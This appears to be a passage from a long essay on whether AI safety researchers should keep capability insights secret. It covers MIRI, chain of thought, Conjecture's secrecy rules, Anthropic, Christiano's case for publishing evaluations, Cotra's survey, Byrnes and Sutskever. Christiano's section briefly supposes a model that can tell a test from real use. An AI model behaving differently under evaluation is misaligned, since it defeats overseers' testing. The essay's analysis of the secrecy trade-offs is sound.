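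Taylor's argument has therefore proved a poor guide to timelines, and the people who claimed secret reasons look more credible than they did. But they could have been right about timelines without any secret reasons, and there is some evidence against MIRI having had special insight into what was coming. When it explained its change of strategy in January 2024, MIRI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, although they already had short timelines. Those systems came from gradient descent, the method MIRI had hoped to replace through its closed research. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about whether AI would advance through neural networks or hand-written symbolic rules had turned out wrong, but that the case for danger had never depended on them. This fits the commenter's suspicion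 in 2019 that safety researchers were no better than others at predicting how AI would advance.

The harm to outsiders is harder to establish. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, relied as late as 2020 on an estimate by Ajeya Cotra that put AGI about thirty years away, and that the funder and its allies promoted such beliefs "at the expense of saner beliefs." If so, withheld reasons may have contributed, because a funder can't easily weigh an opinion whose grounds are partly secret against a detailed published model like Cotra's, which anyone could criticise. But several people with shorter timelines argued for them in public, and nobody has shown that a fuller explanation would have changed the funder's view.

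### What became of the closed research

Two years after closing its research, MIRI acknowledged in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had made limited progress in the work its leaders had been most excited about. It said in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling that work back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), a notice on LessWrong, quotes Soares as saying that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort.

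A commenter had already suggested simple explanations for MIRI's silence, including that the group had produced nothing publishable, or that people enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets. Anyone who assumed in 2019 that MIRI had no secret solution to alignment was right, unlike the critics who assumed the worst about IBM. But a failed approach to alignment could still have produced an idea that would help someone building AI, so the failure does not prove that MIRI had nothing dangerous to hide.

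The public record lacks an account of what went wrong. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some areas of research, what failed and why. This is the "file drawer" problem, in which failed results go unpublished, with safety as the reason. Clark had hoped the policy would generate data about secrecy, and the main result was that a small group worked in private for about three years on something it then largely gave up. Without the details, nobody can tell whether outside criticism would have ended the work sooner.

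MIRI has since become much more public. In *A challenge for AGI organizations* (Bensinger), Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, though they thought the plan was bad, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. This is close to Taylor's position that strategy should be open even when technical details are not. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research, because it had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time and because officials and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It now described candour as a good default and aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

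MIRI also partly followed the 2019 proposal. In the autumn of 2023 it polled most of its researchers on how many years remained until AGI, and it published the result. The median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Most estimates were below ten years, and one was 52. MIRI did not say how much these estimates rested on reasons the researchers would not share.

A reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* said that MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of helping AI developers, and asked for at least a rough account of what the money had bought. A MIRI employee replied that this explanation was "a little overrepresented". The employee said that MIRI had indeed kept research closed by default for that reason, but had other reasons for not publishing full lists of its projects. Mainly, it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one to donors. The employee also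 said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

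## Language models and the argument over what to publish, 2020 to 2024

When MIRI closed its research in 2018, it was worried that deep theories might one day be useful to AI developers. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and soon began letting selected outsiders experiment with it by sending it text over the internet. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It had about 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

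Users of GPT-3 found that it could do well or badly at the same task depending on how they worded the request. Someone without a laboratory could now get better results from a leading AI system by writing a better prompt, and a forum post explaining how to do so amounted to publishing a capabilities idea. Safety-minded researchers had to decide whether to share discoveries that might have taken them an afternoon.

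Scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its developers add parameters, data and computing power, also gave developers a reason to build models larger than GPT-3. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several people who later founded that company worked out these laws in 2019, then led the effort to train GPT-3. OpenAI published the laws, so forecasters could use them to project progress, and developers could estimate how much buying more computers would improve a model. If the researchers had kept the laws private to avoid speeding up AI, they would also have hidden some of the best evidence that progress was not about to stop.

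### How long chain of thought stayed private

A language model that has to answer immediately often gets multi-step problems wrong. Suppose a shop sells 14 boxes of 12 eggs and a customer returns 9 eggs. If the model first writes that 14 × 12 is 168, it can use that result to work out that 168 − 9 is 159, instead of doing the whole calculation at once. Researchers call writing out the intermediate steps *chain of thought*.

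Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, wrote in 2023 that people there had discussed chain of thought before they trained the model. By his account, several people outside the company found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, but it did not spread widely at first because access to GPT-3 was limited and the technique did not yet work very well. In January 2022, researchers at Google published the paper that named it.

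Christiano did not say that OpenAI kept the idea quiet for safety's sake. If it had tried to, the secret would have lasted at most two months after outsiders got the model. The technique then took about another year and a half to become popular. Publishing it in 2020 would have saved people from rediscovering it, but if Christiano is right about why it spread slowly, they would have had a technique that barely worked.

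Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that people in AI hear far too many ideas to try them all, so they ignore most of them unless strong experimental evidence or a respected researcher supports them. Gao thought the value lay in knowing which ideas were correct. On this view, Google's experiments mattered more than the idea, and a laboratory could probably keep such results secret for longer, since outsiders would have to pay to repeat the experiments.

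Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years. Few people were looking for attacks on ciphers in the 1970s, and finding one took a lot of mathematics, whereas anyone with access to GPT-3 could stumble on chain of thought by typing a sentence. An idea that takes a large, expensive training run to test should stay secret longer than the two months reported for chain of thought. That figure is one person's recollection, without names or dates for the people who rediscovered the technique. Chain of thought is also a biased example, since people know about it only because it became public, and nobody can count the ideas from 2020 that are still private.

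Silence can also leave other safety researchers unprepared. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT appeared, which repeatedly prompt a language model to pursue a goal. One commenter on Christiano's argument said that some people had expected such agents, but that they seemed to have completely surprised many others who worried about AI. Developers were discussing these agents freely while worried researchers were careful about what they told each other. The commenter still thought most secrecy policies should stay as they were.

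### Yudkowsky's private model of intelligence

In late 2021 MIRI published transcripts of online conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. In one, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, discussed how far methods like GPT-3's could go.

Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI that went beyond adding layers to existing networks. Because of these ideas, he rejected a then-recent Open Philanthropy estimate of the computing power AGI would need, which relied on comparisons with biology. He would not explain the ideas. He said that if a theory about how to build AGI is true, it is "a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, an argument based on it is unsound.

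He tried to get around this by arguing that learning almost any detail would move Ngo in the same direction. For example, anyone who knows how human bodies and AI systems use energy can see that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other uses. He expected the same to be true of computation.

Ngo replied that details had moved him the other way. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would advance suddenly because human abilities had advanced suddenly by evolution's standards. Then he learned how much of the human jump came from a sharp change in culture, which he did not expect to recur when people train AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI had other advantages, since developers could keep running more of it. Ngo pointed out that it was hard to make the networks of the time use extra computing power when answering. Yudkowsky thought this weakness would lead people to invent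 better designs.

Yudkowsky was right about that. Since 2024 developers have trained models to write long chains of thought, and these models generally do better on hard problems when they have longer to work. Readers can credit him for this because he made the argument in public.

Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky replied, "Not especially that come to mind," and said his view of the future did not usually let him know such things. This is coherent, because someone could know what AGI requires without knowing what less capable systems will do first. But he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction.

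Readers can examine a researcher's reasons if they are published, but otherwise can judge them only by their results. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a researcher's private model of AI is any good. A researcher with a good model would answer yes-or-no questions about AI correctly 80% of the time, and one with a worthless model 50% of the time. Each correct prediction therefore multiplies the odds that the model is good by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After five in a row, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 2.6:1, and the reader's confidence from 20% to 72%. If the researcher makes no predictions, the reader's confidence stays at 20%, however much the researcher knows.

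In 2021, Yudkowsky was fairly sure that GPT-4 would not write correct scientific papers, and he mostly doubted that a GPT-5 with the same design would. He could not rule out that people would get a "shallow" system to do science within five years, but it would surprise him. Ngo predicted that mathematics, like the board game Go, would need only shallow thinking, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was shallower than science. AI has since become very good at mathematics, which counts in favour of both of them.

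The larger claim, that shallow thinking would not be enough for science, is much harder to judge. Yudkowsky allowed that a system able to do science might have built something deep out of shallow pieces. If an AI makes a discovery, he can say that it had become deep, and he may be right. But his distinction between shallow and deep came from the model he would not share, so readers can't apply it.

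Yudkowsky did share a little. When Ngo asked what mental steps inventing nanotechnology would take, he listed some that he hoped would be useless to developers, such as discarding old generalisations and finding new ways to represent a question. Ngo said going through the steps made Yudkowsky's position more compelling, though he wasn't sure how much of this came from a general feeling that intelligence is magic. A partial explanation meant to be harmless can therefore persuade people somewhat, but they may not know whether it should.

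### Written rules at Conjecture and Anthropic

In July 2022 Conjecture published its internal secrecy policy and asked readers to suggest improvements. The policy covers only information that could speed up AGI, such as code or theories that make networks train faster. The company said the policy was not about protecting its reputation. Staff are also forbidden to reveal that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a published technique of this kind, because that would draw attention to it.

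| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every project member and the company's coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as another safety organisation | Every project member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing |

Connor Leahy, the company's head, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. He and the project's leader chose a secrecy level for each new project. Anything that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret. Any employee could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Someone could be added to a secret project only after all its members had a chance to object, and Leahy could veto the addition. Anyone, including executives, who leaked deliberately would lose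 their job.

Conjecture justified the short lists with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

The same arithmetic works against publication, because every member has to agree to it, while one person's request is normally enough to make a project secret. If each of five members independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 59%, and the outsiders still have to approve.

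The policy also leaves historians little evidence. Conjecture told staff to share secret and private information aloud where possible and to keep it out of writing. If someone asked directly, staff were supposed to admit to following a secrecy policy, but otherwise they were usually advised not to imply that they had anything to hide. Flyorov inferred that the Americans had a bomb project because papers stopped appearing, and Conjecture was trying not to leave that kind of clue.

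In March 2023 Anthropic said of its research on making models more capable, "We generally don't publish this kind of work". It said it did not want to speed up progress. But it published methods for making models more helpful and honest, some of which also made the models more commercially valuable. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when publicly available systems had partly caught up.

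For some months in 2022, the best model the public could see was less capable than one that already existed, so AI looked less advanced than it was. That ended in November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the statement, *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities, but not at the front. People who dealt with Anthropic in 2022 still disagree about whether its leaders gave the impression that they would release only second-best models. If the company had published a rule about this, as Conjecture did for its secrets, outsiders could check whether it had followed the rule.

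Anthropic now releases frontier models. Its *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and the start of investor presentations for a share sale on 10 November. Its *Research* page has sections for alignment, economics, engineering and other subjects, but none for research on making models more capable.

Anthropic has also begun to publish figures about the pace of its own AI development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), it acknowledged that outsiders can't see what is happening inside AI laboratories. It reported how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. It also planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they could monitor such figures themselves. Anthropic published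 its *Risk Report* in August 2026 with some passages removed.

Outsiders know much more about what Anthropic's models can do than they did in 2022, but they have less reason to assume that the company keeps its methods private for safety. A company about to sell shares would want to hide its methods from competitors even if it were not worried about AI safety.

### Christiano's case for sharing

In July 2023 Christiano argued for publishing more. At the time he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested whether models such as GPT-4 were becoming dangerous. The team wanted a broader discussion of how much to share, so it asked him to explain his views publicly.

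He wanted evaluators to publish the tasks they set, how particular AI agents performed, and the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He would also let them publish design details that might slightly improve on the best existing agents, if those details were hard to separate from the results. He did not propose that researchers publish every idea for building better AI.

Christiano's argument starts with the harm of underestimating AI. A developer who thinks a model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a developer who wants to be careful may fail by wrongly assuming that a model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments also respond to what AI can do, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". The mechanisms are plausible, but he did not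 calculate that figure and said the effect was hard to quantify.

He then argued that speeding up AI does less harm than people fear, partly because faster progress now uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought a day would be about twice as valuable to safety researchers once AI was very powerful, because they could study the dangerous systems directly.

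Under Christiano's central guesses, the world loses one day now and gets back half a day that is worth twice as much, so it breaks even. If it gets nothing back, it loses the full day. If it gets back 0.9 days, it gains the equivalent of 0.8 days now. Christiano called the sign of the effect ambiguous, since it depends on numbers that nobody has measured. He still thought that speeding up AI in general was harmful on balance, but much less harmful than others believed.

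His other reasons are less speculative. Many people were already trying to build AI as fast as they could and were running short of computing power and trained staff, so getting a few more people excited would not add much. People who worked with language models every day already knew their strengths and weaknesses, so published tests would mostly inform outsiders. Recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which did not depend on a detailed list of flaws. And developers tended to find general tricks on their own, as they had with chain of thought.

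Christiano concluded, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harms. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 20% and sharing removes a tenth of it, or two percentage points, his ratio implies that sharing also adds 0.2 to 0.4 points by accelerating AI development. The ratio summarizes his judgement, and readers can't derive it from the earlier steps of his argument.

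Christiano also argued that agents built around a language model were unusually safe because they work in steps people can read. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He expected developers to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make them harder to check. AutoGPT did not really work in 2023, so the two were arguing about future agents. Developers have since done a lot of the training Habryka expected, although their models also write out much of their reasoning, as Christiano expected. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was probably good, so Christiano's main conclusion doesn't depend on this dispute.

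Other replies were more damaging. One commenter pointed out that getting time back later is worth nothing if the next big advance causes a catastrophe. Another said that working on agents now would also teach people how to build better ones, so the easy improvements might lead to more improvements instead of running out. A third worried that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. The evaluation team replied that it had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare.

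Christiano's best point, that developers already know what testers would tell them, strongly supports publishing test results. It gives much weaker support for publishing a capability critique, because developers would not already have a new explanation of why a method fails.

### What thirty safety researchers thought

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered to fund the kind of work Christiano wanted. It issued two calls for proposals, one for tests of AI agents on difficult real-world tasks and one for studies and forecasts of what language models could do in the near term. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) explained that some experts expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought it would soon run into fundamental limits.

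Ajeya Cotra expected the work to bring advanced AI sooner but thought it worthwhile. To check whether she was subject to the unilateralist's curse, she had first written to 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and 30 replied (*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra, 2023).

Of the 30 people, 11 were positive about the project, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea whether it would do more good than harm, one leaned negative, and nobody was firmly negative. They were less comfortable than this suggests, since 11 of the 30 said their first reaction was to feel torn.

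Cotra chose the sample, and her email told the recipients she thought the benefits outweighed the harm. She also worked for a large funder of their field and knew who had answered, which may have discouraged criticism. But even if all 17 who did not reply were opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. She disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and his organisation's evaluation team could not apply for the money.

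Only eight respondents let her publish their individual answers. Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they found something dangerous. Habryka leaned positive, as long as the money did not pay for much work on building the most advanced agents. He thought a $5 million training run would be bad, but that projects under about $1 million were probably fine.

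Someone later complained about a grant to people whose flagship project was OpenDevin, a free agent that writes software. The Nonlinear Library republished the complaint as audio. Open Philanthropy's staff had said they expected most of the effort to go into measurement, but that testers would sometimes have to build a capable agent to find out what a model could do.

The survey is good evidence that many leading safety researchers wanted outsiders to know more about what language models could do, but Cotra did not ask whether they would publish their own ideas for improving the models.

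### The case for silence

Researchers can't take back an idea once they publish it, so they have good reason to wait when nobody knows whether it is dangerous, particularly if the possible harm is human extinction and the benefit is a somewhat better-informed public.

There are also many more people trying to make AI more capable than trying to make it safe. This imbalance is the main argument for secrecy in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024). Tamsin Leake thought that safety would have to win a race against capabilities, so researchers should ask whether a publication helps safety more than capabilities. An insight into how networks work might help both, but far more people would use it to build stronger systems. Leake therefore wanted safety researchers to share their ideas only in private with people they trusted. Leake also argued that repeating an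 idea that was already public could do further harm, because many people might still not have noticed it.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, prefers to decide case by case what to publish, and has withheld some of his thoughts about the limits of language models. Sometimes he has an idea that, if true, would be very important and would have to be discovered by developers on the way to AGI. He keeps it to himself until somebody else publishes it, and then he can discuss it freely. If the idea is false, the world loses little by his silence. He publishes other work when he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. He finds these decisions stressful and never learns whether they were right, but considers this approach far better than a blanket rule.

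Byrnes's policy is a reasonable way to limit how much his ideas speed up AI capabilities, even if those ideas eventually become public. Delaying an important idea by three years could be very valuable if safety researchers use the time well. But the ideas he has most reason to withhold are also the ones a forecaster would most want to know about.

People who replied to Leake mostly questioned how much builders would gain. One commenter estimated that more than ten times as many people were working directly on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally talented, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10%. By contrast, the commenter assumed that safety research would progress half as fast if its researchers stopped publishing. The comparison fails if safety research occasionally produces something unusually useful to builders. Another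 commenter gave the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which helped OpenAI turn a program that continued text into a popular product. The first commenter doubted that the technique had made that much difference.

Another reply was that outsiders tend to overestimate how new the ideas they keep secret are, because companies keep much of their best work private and outsiders can't easily tell how far it has gone. If they are also too afraid to test an idea, they may go on believing in it indefinitely. Gao added that people who are afraid to talk about capabilities can become afraid to think about them. MIRI's researchers, however, had reported that a promise of secrecy helped them think, so the effect may vary from person to person.

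Byrnes's approach avoids some of these problems because it doesn't treat every idea as dangerous. The case for silence is strongest for the few ideas that are specific, probably correct and unlikely to occur to anyone else soon.

### When it is dangerous to know how strong a rival is

Openness might also do harm by making a race closer. A careful company with a long lead can slow down to work on safety. But if everybody publishes their key ideas, several companies may reach the final stage together, and none can slow down without falling behind.

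Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modeled a related danger mathematically. In their model, two countries race to build a powerful technology. Each starts with a fixed level of capability, *x*, and chooses how much to spend on safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Spending on safety slows a country down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both countries.

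The country with the better performance doesn't always win. Country 1's chance of winning is e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two countries' performances and *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, each country has a 50% chance. With a lead in performance of 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

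If rival countries learn that their capabilities are far apart, the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little reason to take risks, but if they learn that they are close, both may cut back on safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals its lead in capability divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1. The term *η* measures how much each side minds losing, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *η* is 0.9 and the lead is 0.09, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

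When luck matters more, a country gains less by cutting corners, and the first effect is stronger. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, knowing each other's capabilities made the countries safer when *m* was below about 6 and less safe when it was higher. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded that sharing this information is harmful only in a highly decisive race, and advised against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

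They expect a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one. Scaling laws probably made the AI race more decisive, because developers could predict what extra computing power would achieve. If so, the argument for sharing capability levels may have weakened since the early 2020s, but nobody has measured *m* for AI.

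Another result is that the outcome in the model is always at least as safe when the countries don't know their own capabilities as when each knows only its own. This complicates the case for more testing, because a good test can tell a developer, as well as everybody else, how strong its system is. But a developer that doesn't know this may fail to notice that its system has become dangerous. That was Christiano's main worry, and the model doesn't include it.

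The model also keeps each country's capability fixed while information spreads. A published test score shows rivals how strong a laboratory is, whereas a published idea for a better system makes those rivals stronger. The model can therefore help with decisions about publishing test scores, but not with decisions about publishing capabilities ideas.

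## Researchers who doubt current methods and keep their reasons private, 2023 to 2026

Chain of thought was a technique that worked, and people argued about whether to spread it. A safety-minded researcher who thinks language models will stop short of AGI can instead offer an explanation of why they will get stuck. Forecasters would like to read it, and so would developers trying to avoid getting stuck.

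In 2023 Kaj Sotala, who had co-written a paper on AI predictions eleven years earlier, asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum whether and how he should discuss his occasional thoughts about why AGI might be further off than many people in AI safety believed. If he listed the abilities that an AGI would need and that nobody seemed to be making progress on, someone else could use the list as a research plan. He thought that any explanation clear enough to convince people would also be clear enough to start them working on the missing abilities.

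### The costs Sotala listed, and the advice he got

Sotala also listed the harms that would follow if the AI safety community wrongly believed that AGI was near. Many people would suffer needless anxiety, and some would make bad decisions, such as not saving because they expected money to stop mattering soon. Safety researchers would neglect long-term foundational work and lose credibility when AGI failed to arrive. Nearly all of these harms fall on people who already worry about AI. Like MIRI in 2018, he did not mention legislators or forecasters.

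He was unsure how much his reasons would improve anyone's forecast. He suspected that AGI depended more on new insights than on steady effort, and insights are hard to predict. His 2012 paper had used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example, since mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve it. He also considered the argument that somebody else would soon make the same points, which would make publishing both less dangerous and less useful. He thought this weakly favoured publishing, because even a slightly earlier explanation could spare people some distress.

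Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who later argued that people in AI ignore most ideas, told him not to worry too much. Gao reasoned that researchers tend to be convinced of their own direction and are hard to redirect. Often everybody already knows where the bottleneck is and nobody knows how to remove it, so pointing it out doesn't speed anything up. This is a good answer for well-known gaps, but it is less reassuring about explaining why a gap exists. Hochreiter's 1991 account of why recurrent networks failed also specified most of what a better network would need.

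Another commenter, who had talked to people at DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, was sure that many capabilities ideas were already circulating. This person suggested showing the list to someone in those circles and publishing whatever that reader found unoriginal. This would identify the harmless ideas, but it would also reveal the original ones to someone who might work for a company that wants to use them.

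Others preferred telling a few trusted safety researchers in private. When someone objected that this would reach only a small part of the field, the proposer guessed that the most influential 5% of people account for more than 70% of the impact, so informing them would do most of the good. Even if that guess is right, outsiders would still not learn the reasons. Another commenter suggested saying publicly that one sees many bottlenecks but would prefer not to list them, and expected this to shift readers' beliefs somewhat, though less than a list would. However, like one of Dye's managers, a researcher with no list could say the same thing.

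Gordon Seidoh Worley gave the most controversial advice, that people should speak as if AGI were near unless they had extremely strong evidence that it wasn't. He argued that the public can absorb only one simple message at a time. In his view, people who are wrongly told that AGI is near lose some money, reputation and peace of mind but do safety work that was worth doing anyway, while people who are told it is far off may start that work too late.

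Joachim Bartosik objected that Sotala had asked how to talk to people working on AI safety, who need to find out what is true. A commenter called orthonormal agreed that the general public might hear "there's a good chance" as "it will happen", but said that the people who can tell the two apart are the most important to reach and will notice overconfidence. Worley admitted that he had missed the context. He added that he wasn't recommending the message regardless of the facts, because he assumed there was a real chance that AGI was near.

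Worley's policy would mislead readers of the public record more than silence would. In the hypothetical group of a hundred researchers, each doubter who goes quiet narrows the visible gap between the two camps by one, while each who speaks as if AGI were near narrows it by two, because that person is subtracted from one camp and added to the other.

### Byrnes and "the wrong thing"

Steven Byrnes decides case by case what to publish about the limits of language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that people will reach superintelligence through a new kind of AI that learns roughly as the human brain does. By superintelligence he meant an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He wrote that language models would never reach that level, whatever developers added to them, and that this was a belief "which I won't argue for here".

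When a reader asked Byrnes to explain, he replied that he was generally not enthusiastic about arguing over whether language models would reach AGI. If someone wanted superintelligence as fast as possible and didn't worry about the danger, he had no wish to dissuade them from "working on the wrong thing". If someone was preparing for dangerous language models, he thought that work reasonable and would feel bad about interrupting it. Very few people were doing it, and he was not confident enough in his own view to recruit any of them away from it. He then linked to a comment that gave part of his thinking.

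Byrnes is reluctant to persuade the first audience because a convincing case against language models could send more people into the work he considers dangerous. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. Byrnes also complained that campaigns against AI focus on language models, which lets the researchers trying to replace those models present themselves as allies. Almost everyone he could think of who was doing this work described it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thought they were sincere but mistaken, and expected them to convince regulators too.

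Byrnes also wanted safety researchers to have time to prepare. He guessed that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. Safety researchers would therefore have to prepare while the new AI still looked like an obscure academic toy. If he is right, they have longer to do so the longer the big companies spend on language models.

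His reason for not arguing with the second audience concerns how a small number of safety researchers should spend their time, not information hazards. It would hold even if his critique gave developers no help.

Byrnes is nevertheless one of the more forthcoming sceptics. He expected superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he admitted that nobody really knows. He guessed that someone could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence, and rules for giant data centres would help only a little. A legislator can weigh these claims without knowing how the AI would work.

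He has also published a good deal about how it might work. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes a fifteen-part series in which he argues that the brain runs a version of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that nobody has yet invented for machines. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he discussed why he thinks imitating the brain is a plausible route to AGI.

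He even gave part of his case against language models, arguing that they get nearly all their ability from imitating human writing, so they improve quickly until they run out of existing human knowledge. Children don't depend on imitation this way. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had grown up without a grammatical language invented one, and he did not think a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

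Ryan Greenblatt, who expects slower and more visible progress, replied in the comments that he found these arguments unconvincing. He first allowed that Byrnes might be unable to argue his case because the arguments were dangerous, "in which case, fair enough." He then said that early versions of a brain-like AI would probably work badly, and that developers would run them on enormous computers long before anyone could run one on a single graphics card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation, he said. He cited AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and estimated that it needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best players.

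The remark was courteous, but an opponent who accepts that the best arguments may be secret can't conclude much from rebutting the published ones. Byrnes also never hears how Greenblatt would have answered the arguments he kept private.

Byrnes estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assumed that language models would lead smoothly to superintelligence. As a quick check, he scrolled past 20 posts on the Alignment Forum before finding one that didn't rest on this assumption or concern the behaviour of present models. A large survey of AI experts would be better evidence. Silence among doubters can explain only a little of the assumption's prevalence, since most of these people presumably believe it. But a one-sided discussion can affect even people who have reason to doubt the assumption. One reader of Byrnes's essay agreed with it at once and was alarmed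 to have needed the reminder. This reader already knew that an AI could learn from far less data than a language model, since people do, but had stopped thinking about it because everybody was discussing language models.

### Sutskever declines to answer

Unlike Byrnes, Ilya Sutskever did not explain his reluctance. Sutskever helped start the boom in neural networks in 2012 and co-founded OpenAI, where he was chief scientist until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), the company had raised $3 billion and little else was known about it.

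On the Dwarkesh Podcast that November, Sutskever said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how developers would have to rethink training to make a machine learn like that. Sutskever said he had many opinions on this, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and this was one that wasn't. He believed that human learning relies on a principle machines could also use, but said that "circumstances" made it hard to discuss in detail.

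The word "circumstances" could refer to safety or to commercial secrecy, and Sutskever may well have had both motives. The name of his company, Safe Superintelligence, suggests safety. But later in the same interview he said that AI now had more companies than ideas. His company had no product and was spending less than its rivals, so if it had a good idea about learning, that idea was probably its most valuable possession. The company would keep such an idea private even if its founder thought AI was harmless.

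Sutskever still told listeners that he thought a hundred times more computing power would make a difference to present systems but not transform everything, and that the field had returned to an "age of research". He expected an AI that learns like a person, and then surpasses people, within 5 to 20 years. He and Byrnes both thought that present methods lacked something important, yet both gave dates within a few decades. An expert who doubts language models therefore does not necessarily expect a long wait.

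People had little information with which to check Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years. One commenter asked why he had not said 5 to 20 months, or 50 to 200 years. Sutskever doubted that written arguments would settle much, and told Patel that reading an essay about a powerful AI is incomparable to seeing the AI do things. He may be right, but people who want to prepare for such an AI need to start before they can see it.

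### Sceptics who argued in the open

Other researchers who fear AI have argued for longer timelines without giving builders much help. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) estimated a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years or so, and a 40% to 45% chance that it would come in the 45 years after that. His median was around 2075. He gave these numbers reluctantly, because people tend to copy one another's estimates and a single number leaves out the reasoning behind it.

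Tsvi Benson-Tilsen mostly criticised other people's arguments for expecting AGI soon, which he could do without saying what AGI needs. One was that companies were increasing computing power so fast that they would soon pass whatever amount was necessary. He replied that this works only if they were increasing every necessary ingredient, and that the number of people doing original thinking about intelligence was growing much more slowly. Others told him that AI needed just one more thing, such as memory or self-play, where a program learns by competing against itself. He answered that the first working example of an idea is rarely the most powerful one. For example, AlphaZero and, in a sense, evolution both used self-play, but evolution's version was far richer.

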